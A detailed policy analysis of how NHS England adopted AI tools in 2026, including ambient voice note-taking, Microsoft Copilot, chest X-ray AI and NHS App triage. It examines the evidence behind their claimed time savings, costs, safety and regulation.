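Some of this variation arises because a hospital specialist who dictates long letters has more time to save than a GP who types a few lines. The products also differ. *Does ambient voice technology in healthcare really save time?* (Peek, Woodward and colleagues, 2026) describes the first randomised trial of the technology, published in late 2025. One product reduced the time doctors spent writing notes by about 10%, and a second had no benefit. A hospital therefore can't assume that the evidence for Tortus applies to a different tool.

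The gains also varied within the Great Ormond Street study. At the London Ambulance Service, clinicians who assessed patients by telephone handled 2.3 patients an hour with the software, compared with 2.0 for colleagues without it. Ambulance crews using it spent about three minutes less with patients they took to hospital but saw no more patients per shift.

The sites in that study also had a central team that guided them through data protection and security checks, trained clinicians and helped them set up templates, which tell the software how to lay out a note. Interviewees said that good templates made a big difference and were hard to write. At ConfedExpo, Sridharan complained that the NHS often fails to fund this kind of support: "We pay for the tech, but we don't pay for people." He is probably right, but this weakens his argument that hospitals can skip their own trials, because a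 hospital that buys the software without the support should not expect the same results as the study.

So clinicians at most hospitals would probably spend less time typing, but the size of the saving probably won't carry over. Whether they save 40 seconds or eight minutes a patient makes a large difference to whether the software is worth its price.

### What waiting costs

It is harder to show that delay harms patients. Some clinicians in the Great Ormond Street study thought that quicker letters would let GPs change a prescription or order a blood test sooner. That is plausible, but the study did not measure patients' health, and Healthwatch England quotes the Nuffield Trust's view that there is "very little understanding of the outcomes (what those minutes enable)". Peek and colleagues compare this with "releasing time to care", a programme that 70% of acute hospital wards in England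 adopted from 2008, though nobody properly evaluated whether it released any time.

Delay is bad for staff if the software makes their work less tiring. But some interviewees feared that managers would use any time saved to add more patients to their clinics. One said that typing up a distressing consultation helped her process it.

Moving quickly has also caused problems. Peek and colleagues report that in June 2025, two months after ministers encouraged hospitals to use the technology, NHS England warned that many products already in use did not meet its standards and told organisations to pause dealings with those suppliers.

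Staff may use the software even if their hospital holds back. The Usher Institute at the University of Edinburgh reported that 40% of UK GPs said they had used such tools, and warned that relying on them could deprive clinicians of practice in clinical reasoning. GOSH DRIVE noted that some clinicians and GP practices had started using the software without checking that it was secure or that it worked. This unchecked use is a better argument for moving on from pilots than the benefits lost through delay. If staff are going to use the technology anyway, a hospital that chooses one product and monitors it is safer than one that spends another year on a trial while its doctors use whatever they find themselves.

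### Copilot for 505,000 staff

Sridharan also wrongly told the conference that none of the NHS's 1.37 million staff were "allowed to use LLMs at work" (large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT). Digital Health's *Major NHS trial of AI-powered productivity tool delivers cost savings* (2025) had reported the previous October that a basic version of Microsoft's Copilot was available across the NHS, and that more than 50,000 staff were using the full version, which can summarise emails and meetings and draft documents.

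NHS England was about to extend Copilot to 505,000 staff, more than a third of the workforce. *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 14 June that the deal was worth roughly £120 million, or about £240 per person. NHS England's *500,000 NHS staff to get new artificial intelligence tools* said the rollout followed a trial with more than 30,000 workers in 90 NHS organisations, which found that Copilot could save an average of 43 minutes per person per day.

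The 43 minutes came from participants' own estimates of the time they had saved. People are not very good at judging this. They may remember the report that Copilot drafted in seconds and forget the half hour they spent correcting another. Staff who like a tool are also likely to give higher estimates.

NHS England converted the saving of 43 minutes a day into two working days a month, or about 15 hours over 21 working days. It also gave the saving as five weeks a year, which is correct only if someone saves 43 minutes on all 260 weekdays, including bank holidays and annual leave.

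In 2025 the NHS said a full rollout could save up to 400,000 hours a month. Government Technology's *NHS AI trial saves time and money* attributes 83,333 of those hours to the million or so online meetings that NHS staff hold each month and 271,000 to 10.3 million emails, which together make about 354,000. The meetings figure is exactly five minutes for each of one million meetings, and the emails figure is about a minute and a half per email. Both look like an assumed saving per task multiplied by the number of tasks.

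Healthcare Management's *NHS AI trial delivers 'unprecedented' time and cost savings* reported that the NHS had based its estimate of the savings in pounds on 100,000 users. If the 400,000 hours referred to the same users, each would save four hours a month, about a quarter of what 43 minutes a day implies. By June 2026 NHS England was claiming "millions of hours" a month. Multiplying 43 minutes a day by 505,000 staff gives over seven million hours a month, but that assumes they save as much as the trial's participants believed they had.

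In an earlier trial, the Government Digital Service (2025) gave Copilot to 20,000 government employees from September to December 2024, then combined usage data with a survey and five focus groups. According to Microsoft, those employees reported saving an average of 25 minutes a day, a little under 60% of the NHS figure for the same product. Project delivery staff reported saving more than 35 minutes. The NHS and the civil service employ people in different jobs, so both averages could be right. But both averages are self-reported, and usage data can show only that people opened Copilot, not that they finished their work sooner.

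Copilot is an example of what can happen when an organisation stops piloting. The NHS went from 30,000 users in a trial to half a million without first finding out whether the time savings were real. A low standard of evidence can be reasonable for an office tool that costs £240 a head, because even a modest saving could justify the cost and a badly summarised email is less likely to harm anyone than an error in a clinical note. It would still be better to call the 43-minute saving an estimate by users than a finding.

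### New money for an old tool and six new ones

On the night of the ConfedExpo session, ministers announced £20 million to take chest X-ray AI to every trust in England by 2029, as Digital Health reported the next morning in *Govt pledges £20m to roll out AI X-ray tools across NHS* (2026). The announcement also included £8.1 million to develop and test six other technologies at 12 NHS trusts and one GP partnership in England and Scotland. The six include digital therapy and tools that analyse CT scans and heart tracings, for conditions ranging from heart failure and stroke to tic disorders.

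On the day NHS leaders asked hospitals to stop piloting, the government paid for more pilots. The two are compatible because nobody yet knows whether those six technologies work well enough to be worth buying, and a first test is how the NHS would find out. Sridharan was objecting to repeat pilots, such as a tenth hospital timing its doctors with and without the same kind of note-taking software.

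The distinction is less clear for chest X-rays. The UK government announced the £20 million eleven weeks after the LungIMPACT trial found that AI prioritisation had no measurable benefit for lung cancer patients. In its announcement, the government did not mention the trial and said that the six new technologies will follow "the same path" if they are effective.

Ministers based their case for the spending on faster reporting times. They could have taken account of the trial by presenting the software mainly as a check for missed cancers, a use LungIMPACT did not test.

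The sum is similar to that of the first round. If all of it goes to the 70 or so trusts that were not in the AI Diagnostic Fund, each will get a little under £300,000, compared with about £330,000 per trust in 2023. Matthew Hopkins of the NHS Alliance, which represents health service leaders, welcomed the money but said long-term success would need continued capital funding so that every organisation had the infrastructure and training to use the tools safely.

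### Lessons from the AI Exemplars

The Government Digital Service published its review of the AI Exemplars, the government's set of AI projects, the day after the session. The review found that departments were already good at choosing uses for AI and piloting them, but that projects then ran into similar obstacles. Teams struggled to show early on that a tool was worth having, procurement rules slowed them down, and their data was often not ready.

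Departments had also been solving the same problems separately, just as trusts in the fund repeated one another's safety and data protection checks. GDS wants the centre of government to remove shared obstacles once and to back a smaller number of large projects.

If GDS is right about the obstacles, telling hospitals to stop piloting will not achieve much by itself. A hospital with a grant for a pilot but no budget for a full contract may do nothing instead.

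GDS measured success rather loosely. One of its examples is an AI tool that has summarised more than 150,000 meetings in the probation service, where staff supervise offenders in the community. The tool does a similar job to ambient voice technology in hospitals, and the figure has the same weakness as Alder Hey's 90% figure for letters. It shows that staff use the tool, but not how accurate the summaries are or what staff do with any time it saves.

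GDS also concluded that pilots "need to be designed to inform what comes next", which may be its most useful lesson for the NHS. Before a pilot starts, someone with a budget should write down which results would lead to a purchase and which would end the project.

### Which pilots to stop

Pilots of ambient voice technology continued after June. In November, Healthcare Today's *Emergency clinicians in Leeds benefit from AI note-taking tool* (2026) reported that a pilot in the emergency department at Leeds Teaching Hospitals had found that the software helped free up clinicians' time. The Royal Devon trust had already used the technology for over 2,500 outpatient consultations when it planned a study in emergency care. The NIHR, which funds health research, says that study will look at the safety and quality of the records as well as the time saved.

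Both of these studies are valuable, because the national projection for emergency departments came from a single hospital and they add results from a second and third. The Devon study should be the more informative, because it also covers whether the records are safe and whether hospitals communicate better with GPs.

The NHS has accepted that important questions remain. *Evaluation of Ambient Voice Technology in the National Health Service in England* (Morris, Shand and colleagues, 2026) sets out plans for an independent study of four trusts, with results due in February 2027. Where hospital records allow, the researchers will compare consultations that used the software with others in the same service that did not. They also want to find out what staff do with any time they save, and to identify what further evidence is needed "before national roll-out can be recommended with confidence".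 Sridharan, by contrast, thinks the evidence is already sufficient. The study will not examine whether the notes are accurate or ask patients about their experience.

In November 2026, Health Innovation West Midlands, a regional body that helps the NHS adopt new technology, was still telling hospitals that the effects on cost and safety were "not well understood", though it also offered to help them buy the software.

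Sridharan is right that hospitals should stop running one common kind of pilot, in which a hospital gives the software to a dozen enthusiastic outpatient doctors and asks them a few months later whether it saved time. They will almost certainly say yes, and nobody will have learned anything new. But the evidence is not yet good enough to promise a particular saving, and it is weakest on errors, which matter most to patients.

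Hospitals can answer the remaining questions while they roll the software out. A trust with 40 clinics cannot train everyone in the same week, so some will have to wait. If it chose the order at random, it could fairly compare clinics using the software with those still waiting, at little extra cost. The trust could measure how many patients each group saw and how quickly letters went out, and ask a clinician to check a sample of notes from both groups for mistakes. NHS England could have done the same with Copilot licences, and ministers still could with chest X-ray AI, because the remaining trusts will not all receive it at once.

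## The £10 billion plan of 4 July 2026

Less than four weeks after senior NHS figures told hospitals to stop repeating AI pilots, NHS England announced how it would spend £10 billion on technology over three years. The money is for technology, digital services and data in general, although the title of the announcement, *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times*, mentions only AI. Besides AI, it will pay for a Single Patient Record that specialists across the service can open, a virtual hospital called NHS Online, digital rehabilitation for common heart and lung conditions, systems for managing urgent and planned care, and stronger cyber security.

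The government had already allocated the money in the 2025 Spending Review. In *Health Services*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, Smyth (2025) put the amount at "up to £10 billion" and said it was nearly 50% more than the NHS was then investing.

### How much is for AI

NHS England did not say how much of the £10 billion is for AI. The nearest thing to a budget is an internal "NHS tech, digital & data delivery plan", which the analysis firm Future Health Intelligence saw in March. The plan divided £7.4 billion among seven programmes up to 2030, according to Digital Health News' *DHSC and NHSE internal plan pledges £7.4bn digital investment* (2026). The two largest, at about £2.5 billion each, were "frontline productivity" and services that patients use directly, such as the NHS App. The Treasury had not yet approved the plan, and the July announcement does not account for the extra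 £2.6 billion.

That document gave a separate figure for one AI tool, setting aside £200 million in the first year for a national rollout of ambient voice technology. If NHS England spent the same in each of the three years, this note-taking software would cost £600 million, or 6% of the £10 billion. The App's triage tool and Copilot would add to that, but AI could still be a fairly small part of the total.

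### What NHS England promised

The announcement contained three large AI commitments.

| Tool | Who is to get it | By when |
|---|---|---|
| AI triage in the NHS App | More than 200,000 patients | July 2027 |
| AI triage in the NHS App | All App users | April 2028 |
| Ambient voice technology | Hospitals nationally, starting with appointments that need no overnight stay | No end date |
| Microsoft Copilot | More than 500,000 staff | No date |

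The first 200,000 triage patients will be in London, according to HTN's *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits* (2026). For ambient voice technology, NHS England named four trusts in south-west London that together have tens of thousands of staff. It also said Alder Hey and Manchester's hospitals were extending their programmes to more than 3,000 clinicians.

The dates show little sign of the acceleration NHS England claimed for the rollout. The government's 10 Year Health Plan of July 2025 had already promised the triage tool by 2028, and the Copilot deal was public in June. The main new element was the intermediate step in London.

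The triage target also covers only availability. NHS England could meet it by adding a button to everyone's App in April 2028, even if few patients used it. Clow and Hope reported in *The NHS App, from digital front door to lifelong companion* that three in four people in England, roughly 43 million, have the App, but only 27% of the population use it in a given month.

### How the plan is meant to reach the whole service

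Unlike the chest X-ray software, the App is a product that NHS England runs itself and that patients already have on their phones, so 60-odd trusts do not need to install anything. HTN's *NHS App £160 million contract awarded to IBM* (2026) reported that IBM would help develop the App under a contract worth up to £160 million. The contract ends on 31 March 2028, at the same time as the deadline for national triage.

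GP practices still have to deal with the requests that come in. NHS England's planning framework requires them to make 95% of the appointments that follow triage available through the App by 2028/29, according to Healthcare Management's *AI smart triage GP booking system integrated with the NHS App*. Liz Clow and Rachel Hope, who work on the App, also asked local NHS bodies to write adoption plans and appoint an "app ambassador".

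Note-taking software is closer to the old model, since each organisation chooses and buys its own. *Fit for the Future* (2025), the Department of Health and Social Care's 10 Year Health Plan, proposed a national purchasing framework to make this easier, on the grounds that "the problem is not one of adoption but of scale". In a framework, a central buyer checks suppliers and agrees terms once, and local organisations then order from those suppliers. Digital Health News' *What does the 10 year health plan mean for digital?* reported that the government planned the framework for 2026 and 2027, and that it would be open to every NHS organisation and come with help in adopting the technology safely.

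A framework deals with fragmented buying, which was an obstacle for earlier tools, but each hospital must still connect, approve and test what it buys. The AI Diagnostic Fund had a national purchasing system and still ran about a year late.

The 2025 plan left many decisions to local bodies and relied partly on regional boards' own innovation budgets. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Impact statement 10 Year Health Plan* said that local bodies would design and carry out many of the plan's proposals. The July 2026 announcement was more centralised, with NHS England and the health secretary, James Murray, choosing the priorities, although Jim Mackey, NHS England's chief executive, still referred to "supporting local leaders to adopt them".

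It was unclear what would happen if local leaders declined to take part. Ciarán Devane, chief executive of the NHS Alliance, wanted them to have as much discretion as possible. In Healthcare Management's *AI triage and ambient voice technology among £10bn NHS innovations*, he asked which parts of the programme would be compulsory and how the money would reach local organisations. The funding question matters in practice because a hospital that expects a national grant next year has little reason to spend its own money this year.

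Digital staff may be harder to find than funding. The internal plan proposed spending half of the investment on changing how staff work, which would address a common complaint about earlier programmes. But it also warned that about 35% of digital posts could be vacant nationally, so its ambitions "may not be deliverable". Pritesh Mistry of The King's Fund, a health think tank, made a similar point in July, and added that existing technology varies so much between hospitals and practices that patients could benefit far more in some places than in others.

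### How the App's triage tool works

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. A patient describes the problem in the App, and the software chooses its next questions based on the answers. It might ask someone with a rash for a photograph, and someone with back pain whether their legs feel numb. It then writes a summary for the GP practice. According to HTN, a clinician reviews the summary and the practice phones or texts the patient about what to do next.

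The possible destinations are a GP appointment, a pharmacy, an emergency department, a community service or advice on self-care. NHS England believes many people who now see a GP do not need one. Clow and Hope say 40% of people at GP surgeries and emergency departments could go elsewhere, but they give no source.

It is less clear whether a clinician reviews every case. HTN described a review before the patient hears anything, and Clow and Hope wrote that the App's triage "will include clinical review". But NHS England described a tool that either sends patients straight to a suitable service or passes their details to clinicians, who decide how urgent the case is. If so, the software could send some patients to a pharmacy without anyone at the practice reading their answers.

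A triage tool that sends people away by itself lacks an important safety check that AI for chest X-rays has. A trained person still reports on each X-ray, so an AI error harms the patient only if that person also misses the problem or the software misleads them.

Requiring a clinician to read every summary would also slow the advice down. The 10 Year Health Plan promised "instant advice" and a "doctor in the pocket of every patient", as quoted in Pulse's *‘GP in your pocket’ AI function necessary to meet patient demand*. If every case needs a clinician's review, advice at two in the morning will probably not be instant unless NHS England staffs the service round the clock. Clow and Hope made a more modest claim than the health plan, writing of the App that "it's not a doctor or nurse".

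Their own prototype nevertheless went further than the Sussex trial. They imagined Alex, a 39-year-old former smoker with diabetes and a cough that has lasted four weeks. The App asks him questions, refers him for tests and lets him book them, all within a few minutes. This would save Alex a phone call and perhaps a GP appointment. He would still have to wait for the tests, and every patient the App referred too readily would lengthen the queue.

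### Who makes it, and who regulates it

In the UK, software that helps diagnose patients or decide how urgently they need care generally counts as a medical device. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates these devices and applies stricter rules to those in higher risk classes. NHS England did not state the triage tool's supplier or risk class when it announced the rollout.

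The App tool may well be a product from the company Visiba, though neither NHS England nor the University of Oxford, which is leading a study of that product, identifies it as such. Clow told a conference in March that NHS England was working with "third party technology" at a couple of GP practices that were already buying AI triage. Wealden Ridge Medical Partnership, the practice in the Sussex trial, is also testing the Visiba product in the Oxford study, and patients reach it through the NHS App. Transformation Partners' *How AI is transforming urgent and emergency care* describes Visiba's software as a chatbot that can analyse photographs and prepares a case for a clinician to review before calling the patient back, which is very close to HTN's description of the App tool.

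The App also offers a commercial AI triage tool, Rapid Health's Smart Triage, which is available to more than a million patients at over 200 GP practices and groups of practices, according to Digital Health News' *AI tool allows a million patients to book appointments via NHS App*. That is about five times as many people as NHS England's tool is due to reach in its first year. If NHS England's tool becomes standard in 2028, practices that have bought another tool will need to know whether they can keep it.

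The regulations may change. HTN reported that, in research for a national commission on regulating AI in healthcare, 73% of respondents thought the current framework was not enough to ensure safety and performance. About 61% thought the requirements for clinical evidence were insufficient, and 65% wanted more monitoring of products after they go on sale. A tool due to reach everyone by April 2028 could face new rules partway through its rollout.

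### The Sussex trial

Wealden Ridge is a rural partnership with 23,000 patients and four surgeries. NHS England said that the partnership's trial had cut the number of people queuing on the phone by 29% and that patient satisfaction had not fallen. The 29% cut was the only figure it gave for the tool's effect.

Shorter phone queues help patients because many practices release their appointments at eight in the morning, and those who cannot get through may have to try again the next day. Ragu Rajan, the senior partner, said the tool had given clinicians "back the time" to use their judgement. He runs the practice, so he is well placed to know, but he is also describing his own project.

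A small fall in calls can shorten a phone queue by a much larger percentage, so the figure does not mean that 29% of patients stopped phoning. Suppose 80 people call in the first hour and the receptionists can answer 60, leaving 20 in the queue. If six of the callers use the App instead, only 14 are left waiting. The queue is 30% shorter, even though calls have fallen by less than 8%. This helps the callers who are waiting, but the percentage is a poor measure of how many patients used the AI.

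The 29% figure is even weaker evidence about workload. Somebody still has to deal with each request that arrives through the App, and people who would not have waited on the phone may send one because it is easy. *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool*, in the GP magazine Pulse, noted that NHS England had not published how many patients used the tool, whether requests had simply moved online, or whether practices' total workload had fallen. *NHS App gets AI triage in GBP 10bn tech overhaul* (Stan, 2026) reported that nobody had independently published the 29% figure.

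The most serious gap is safety. A triage tool can treat an urgent problem as minor (under-triage), such as by telling a man with chest pain to rest at home, or send someone with a minor problem to urgent care (over-triage), such as by sending a woman with a cold to the emergency department. Either mistake would shorten the phone queue as much as a correct decision, because the patient would no longer be waiting to speak to a receptionist.

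To count such mistakes, NHS England would need to follow patients after triage. It could check how many of those sent to a pharmacy or told to care for themselves went to hospital within a week, and ask clinicians to judge a sample of cases without seeing the software's advice. One practice could test whether this was feasible, but would be too small to give a reliable error rate for rare emergencies.

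Evidence from other tools gives good reason to check. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation* (Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues, 2026) puts the accuracy of digital symptom checkers at roughly 48% to 90%. This range covers various tools, so it is not an estimate for the App. The paper also reports that most research on AI triage comes from hospitals, with little from general practice, where patients first describe a problem. A method that works for emergency department patients may do less well for the much larger number of people whose symptoms are vague and usually harmless.

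Shaw and colleagues were also concerned about who benefits. People with poor English, disabilities or an unreliable internet connection can find online forms hard to use, and staff often do extra work behind the scenes to help them. NHS England said that patients would still be able to phone or visit, but this will only protect people who cannot use the App if practices keep enough staff on the phones after the queues get shorter.

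### The objections, and NHS England's reply

Doctors and researchers objected mainly that the plan put wide use before evidence. BMJ Group's *AI might help the NHS—but we need to build the evidence* contrasted the programme with new medicines, which need regulatory approval, an assessment by NICE and, normally, randomised trials before the NHS uses them widely. Tim Horton of the Health Foundation, a research charity, told Pulse that the NHS still had no long-term strategy for AI across the health system and risked "piecemeal adoption". He also asked the NHS to track how many people used the new tools. In a Health Foundation survey of 8,000 patients and 2,000 NHS staff, only 49% said they would use the App's AI advice.

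NHS England had partly replied in March, when Pulse asked Clow about patients' and clinicians' hesitancy. She said it was "starting small" and would expand to trials with very small groups of users once it understood enough. She also argued that demand on GPs would not go away and that "the money isn't there" to meet it in the old ways. This argument is serious because patients who cannot get through to a practice also come to harm, and nobody triages them. Many already ask commercial chatbots, and Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, had warned that GPs increasingly have to begin appointments by correcting what AI has told their patients. An NHS tool backed by a clinician could be safer than those chatbots.

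But the argument supports trying the tool without settling how fast to expand it. In March, Clow planned to learn from small groups and then scale up. By July, NHS England had set the date for everyone, and Murray was "certain" that the technologies he had chosen would get patients to the right care faster.

In August, NHS England conceded in *Estimated impact of the £10 bn investment in NHS’s technology* (2026) that the evidence was weaker for innovative services, such as ambient voice technology and AI triage. Five months earlier, the internal delivery plan had called the productivity case for ambient voice technology proven and its rollout a "no regrets" priority. NHS England justified going ahead by saying that "patients expect us to be adopting these technologies at speed", and it promised to keep studying the benefits as it did so. A survey in which about half of people said they would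 use the triage tool is weak support for the claim about patients' expectations.

### Where the £41 billion comes from

NHS England said in July that the whole programme would "generate £41 billion in total benefits over the next decade". It first published a breakdown of that figure on 18 August, when it also raised the estimate to £43 billion by March 2036. The March delivery plan had put the ten-year benefit at about £36.6 billion.

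The total comes from business cases for seven programmes, which together list 261 benefits. Officials reduced the value of each benefit by a "confidence" percentage in case it was not fully achieved.

| Programme | Estimated benefit | Confidence in individual benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Patient-facing services, including the App | £15.9bn | 20–95% |
| Frontline productivity, including ambient voice technology | £15.3bn | 2–30% |
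| Connecting care, including the Single Patient Record | £5.7bn | 5–70% |
| Core infrastructure, including Microsoft services | £4.8bn | 30–90% |
| Federated Data Platform, which links NHS organisations' data | £0.8bn | 20–70% |
| Operational excellence | £0.7bn | 10–90% |
| Cyber security | £0.1bn | 60% |

Officials were unusually candid about their confidence in the benefits. In the frontline productivity programme, which includes AI note-taking, they gave no benefit a confidence level above 30%. The programme's benefits must therefore have totalled at least £51 billion before officials marked them down to £15.3 billion.

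Such heavy discounts make the estimate more cautious than it appears from the round number in the announcement, but they also make it depend on judgement. If officials had counted 15% of a benefit instead of 20%, its estimated value would have been a quarter lower. They set the percentages with experienced assessors and in workshops. The breakdown does not give the percentage for ambient voice technology or AI triage, or the trial results behind either.

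Much of the total is staff time, which NHS England values by multiplying the hours a tool should save by the hourly cost of the staff. If 1,000 clinicians each saved 15 minutes a day and cost £40 an hour, NHS England would count a benefit of £10,000 a day, although the hospital's wage bill would be the same. In the frontline programme, it treats all such productivity savings as "non-cash releasing". The time has value if staff use it to see patients sooner, but it will not pay back the £10 billion.

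The figures also count only benefits, not the cost of running seven programmes for ten years, so subtracting £10 billion from £41 billion does not give the net benefit. Most of the benefits come late. In the March plan, only £8.2 billion of the £36.6 billion would arrive in the first four years, not much more than the £7.4 billion the NHS was to spend.

It is impossible to tell how much of the £43 billion depends on the App's AI. BMJ Group wrote that the triage tool and ambient voice technology should deliver much of the gain, and the internal plan projected large savings from note-taking. But the £15.9 billion for patient-facing services covers 71 benefits, including fewer missed appointments, less obesity, contraception advice from pharmacists and savings on prescription pads. Most of the examples NHS England lists under triage involve letting patients refer themselves to a service, which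 does not necessarily need AI.

The July announcement also claimed that the programme would deliver about half of the commitments in the 10 Year Health Plan. NHS England explained in August that about half of those commitments refer to technology, digital systems or data. The figure is therefore a count of commitments on those subjects and doesn't show whether the NHS will keep them. Digital Health News had reported in March that digital investment would deliver 49% of the plan's productivity targets, which is a different and much more demanding claim.

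### One practice, then everyone

Ministers took longer to promise chest X-ray AI to every trust. Suppliers tested their products in hospitals before the AI Diagnostic Fund began, and the fund then covered about half of England's acute trusts while independent researchers followed the early sites. The promise came three years after the fund's launch.

NHS England plans to extend the triage tool from the Sussex trial to all App users in less than two years. The London stage multiplies the number of patients by about nine, and the national stage multiplies it again by more than 200. NHS England can expand the tool faster because it controls the App. It should also be able to correct or withdraw a faulty tool centrally, but a fault would reach everybody just as quickly.

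The longer route left time for the LungIMPACT trial, but it did not guarantee that evidence would decide the matter, since ministers extended chest X-ray AI despite the trial's result. The London stage is the best opportunity to find out whether the App's tool is safe, because 200,000 patients should be enough to reveal problems that one practice could not. In its July announcement, NHS England did not say what it would measure in London or what result would delay the national date. The trade magazine *National Health Executive* drew a firmer conclusion in *NHS accelerates £10bn AI rollout to modernise care*, telling managers that AI was "no longer a pilot-phase innovation".

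Two studies should report before April 2028. Shaw and colleagues, at Oxford and the research institute RAND Europe, are due to finish theirs by the end of January 2027. They are examining how practices use AI triage, what could go wrong when it moves into the App and how the NHS should monitor it. Their interviews and workshops can identify risks but are not designed to count missed emergencies.

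The other is the University of Oxford study with Visiba, one of the six projects the government gave £8.1 million to in June. It runs until August 2027 and tests whether triage improves when the software also draws on a patient's medical history. Current systems rely almost entirely on the symptoms people describe, so they can treat two patients with the same cough alike even if one has serious lung disease. The researchers will measure waits for same-day care, continuity of care and value for money. Their test site is Wealden Ridge, the practice whose trial NHS England had already called successful.

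## Putting the plan into daily use, July to December 2026

By early December 2026, five months after NHS England set out its £10 billion plan, there was plenty of public information about what the NHS had bought but very little about what staff and patients were using. A contract or licence only allows someone to use a tool, and a site can count as live even if only one clinic uses it. NHS England does not appear to have published a national count of use for any of the plan's three main AI tools.

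| Tool | Bought or promised | Known to be live | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI triage in the NHS App | More than 200,000 patients in London by July 2027 | One GP partnership in Sussex | No figure |
| Ambient voice technology | A Midlands contract open to 70,000 clinicians | Four trusts under that contract, and others elsewhere | Figures from single trusts only |
| Microsoft Copilot | 505,000 licences | No count since the rollout began | No figure |
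| Chest X-ray AI | £20 million to reach every trust by 2029 | 64 trusts in July, through the original fund | 3.2 million X-rays by July |

Progress on the triage tool, which Pulse calls "My NHS GP", is the hardest to track. NHS England's deadline for reaching the London patients is next summer, so it is not late. But news coverage since the summer seems only to repeat the target, without giving the number of Londoners who have the tool.

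Rob Dale's July figures for chest X-rays cover trusts that the AI Diagnostic Fund had already paid for, so they don't measure progress on the extension. It is unclear how many of the roughly 70 remaining trusts have chosen a supplier. In the first round, the earliest trusts went live about six months after ministers allocated the money. At that pace, even if the new money had arrived in June, the first of the remaining trusts would not go live until December.

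### Contracts for note-taking software

Ambient voice technology has the largest gap between contracts and use. On 15 July, NHS England's *Midlands leads the way on ambient voice technology* (2026) described the region as the first to buy it at scale, for all its 1,239 GP practices and over 70,000 clinicians at 15 trusts.

The deal is a purchasing framework, so each organisation still has to order the software. According to The Dudley Group's *NHS launches largest ever procurement of AI clinical documentation*, two trusts ran the competition and chose a single supplier, Heidi. The Dudley, Walsall and Royal Wolverhampton trusts went live in May 2026, followed by Sandwell and West Birmingham. The 70,000 figure therefore counts clinicians who could get the software, most of whom work at trusts that The Dudley Group did not name as live.

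The framework is still a good example of building on a pilot. By its own figures, Dudley had cut documentation time by 80% in a same-day emergency unit and reduced a six-month backlog of rheumatology letters to 14 days. Its staff then wrote a clinical safety case and a business case for other trusts to reuse. Those trusts' committees may not accept them, since many trusts in the AI Diagnostic Fund insisted on their own forms.

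Other hospitals have made separate arrangements. Leicester's and Northamptonshire's hospitals signed a joint deal in March for more than 10,000 clinicians and expect to use the software in about 2.5 million outpatient appointments a year, according to IT Brief UK's *NHS trusts launch major AI voice rollout for clinicians* (2026). HTN's *Kingston and Richmond starts roll out of ambient voice tech* (2026) reported that the south-west London trust began at the end of July with its emergency department and two outpatient specialties. The supplier Accurx told CMOtech UK that more than 40 trusts used its product, but that count could include trusts where only one small team uses it.

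Figures for actual use are rare. The Royal Devon trust, the first to build the technology fully into its electronic patient record, reported using it in over 2,700 outpatient consultations since a September launch. If Leicester and Northamptonshire meet their plan, they will pass that total in less than half a day.

Jim Mackey, NHS England's chief executive, told HTN in July that the organisation was introducing the tools "as quickly as possible across the NHS". On 29 July his technology chief, Rob Thompson, wrote to trusts and regional boards that NHS England was setting up national support (*Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products*, 2026). Hospitals will get help with installation, contracts and changing how staff work, starting with outpatient clinics. Trusts that have already succeeded with the technology will form a Centre of Excellence to share what they have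 learned.

Similar help made a difference in earlier programmes, but this time it came late. According to The Dudley Group, NHS England had expected trusts and boards to adopt the technology from April, nearly four months before Thompson's letter.

NHS England is also still backing pilots, including the Royal Devon's 12-month study in emergency care, according to the NIHR HealthTech Research Centre's *Exeter HealthTech Research Centre supports Royal Devon pilot*.

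### Half a million Copilot licences

NHS England expected more than 500,000 staff to have Copilot by October 2026. It planned to centrally allocate licences to each trust based on headcount, typically starting at around 2,000. TechRadar's *Microsoft rolls out Copilot AI tools* reported a slower schedule of 200,000 users within six months and up to 505,000 within a year.

The two schedules differ by about 300,000 people in early December if both are counted from the June announcement. Both could be right if October was the date for issuing licences and the slower schedule allows time to train people. NHS England does not seem to have published a count that would settle the question.

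Allocating licences by headcount is quick and reasonably fair, but it gives the software to many people who never asked for it. The consulting firm Accenture had given Copilot to all 743,000 of its employees, and Constantin reported that 89% of one group of 200,000 used it at least once a month. Accenture had paid for one-to-one training and other support. The main reason people elsewhere stopped using Copilot was that they did not trust its answers.

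Microsoft (2026) promised the NHS an extensive training programme, so high uptake is possible. But monthly use would be a weak measure, because someone who asks for one email summary in November counts as an active user, just like someone who actually saves 43 minutes a day.

The deal also allows NHS England to build AI "agents", programs that carry out tasks for staff. Half a million people may therefore get a more powerful product than the one that 30,000 of them tried.

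### What the medicines regulator changed

Thompson's letter accompanied new guidance from the medicines regulator, the MHRA. Until then, suppliers had to register their software as a Class I medical device, the lowest risk class, to join the NHS's register of note-taking products. Under the MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), software is not a medical device if its maker intends it only to transcribe or summarise a consultation, draft a letter or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review. Software that suggests diagnoses or treatments, or orders tests by itself, is a medical device.

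Whether a product is a medical device depends on what its maker intends it to do, which the MHRA judges partly by the advertising. In one of the MHRA's examples, two products have the same function, summarising a conversation, but only the second is a medical device, because its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". A disclaimer does not exempt a product with an "insights" button that proposes diagnoses.

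Trusts therefore have to check products closely both before and after buying them. Suppose a hospital buys a tool that only writes summaries, and six months later the supplier adds a feature that recommends follow-up tests. The hospital may then be using a medical device without the right certificate. Thompson told boards by letter to review any change in what a product does and to make sure their contracts let them audit the product and deal with new risks, including when the supplier updates the AI model. Clinicians remain responsible for checking everything the software writes before anyone relies on it.

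The letter also told trusts to buy products that connect to their electronic patient record. Digital Health's *NHS backs rollout of integrated AVT as part of £10bn tech funding* had reported that NHS England would favour these over standalone tools. This preference makes sense because staff using standalone tools must copy notes from one system to another, but it leaves hospitals with old record systems further behind.

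The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* objected that a summary is more than a record of what people said, because the software selects what is important enough to include. If it leaves out something relevant, a doctor may make a worse decision even if the software suggests no diagnosis. The college also disliked that regulation could depend on how a company markets its product, and warned that clinicians and trusts would bear more of the responsibility for mistakes.

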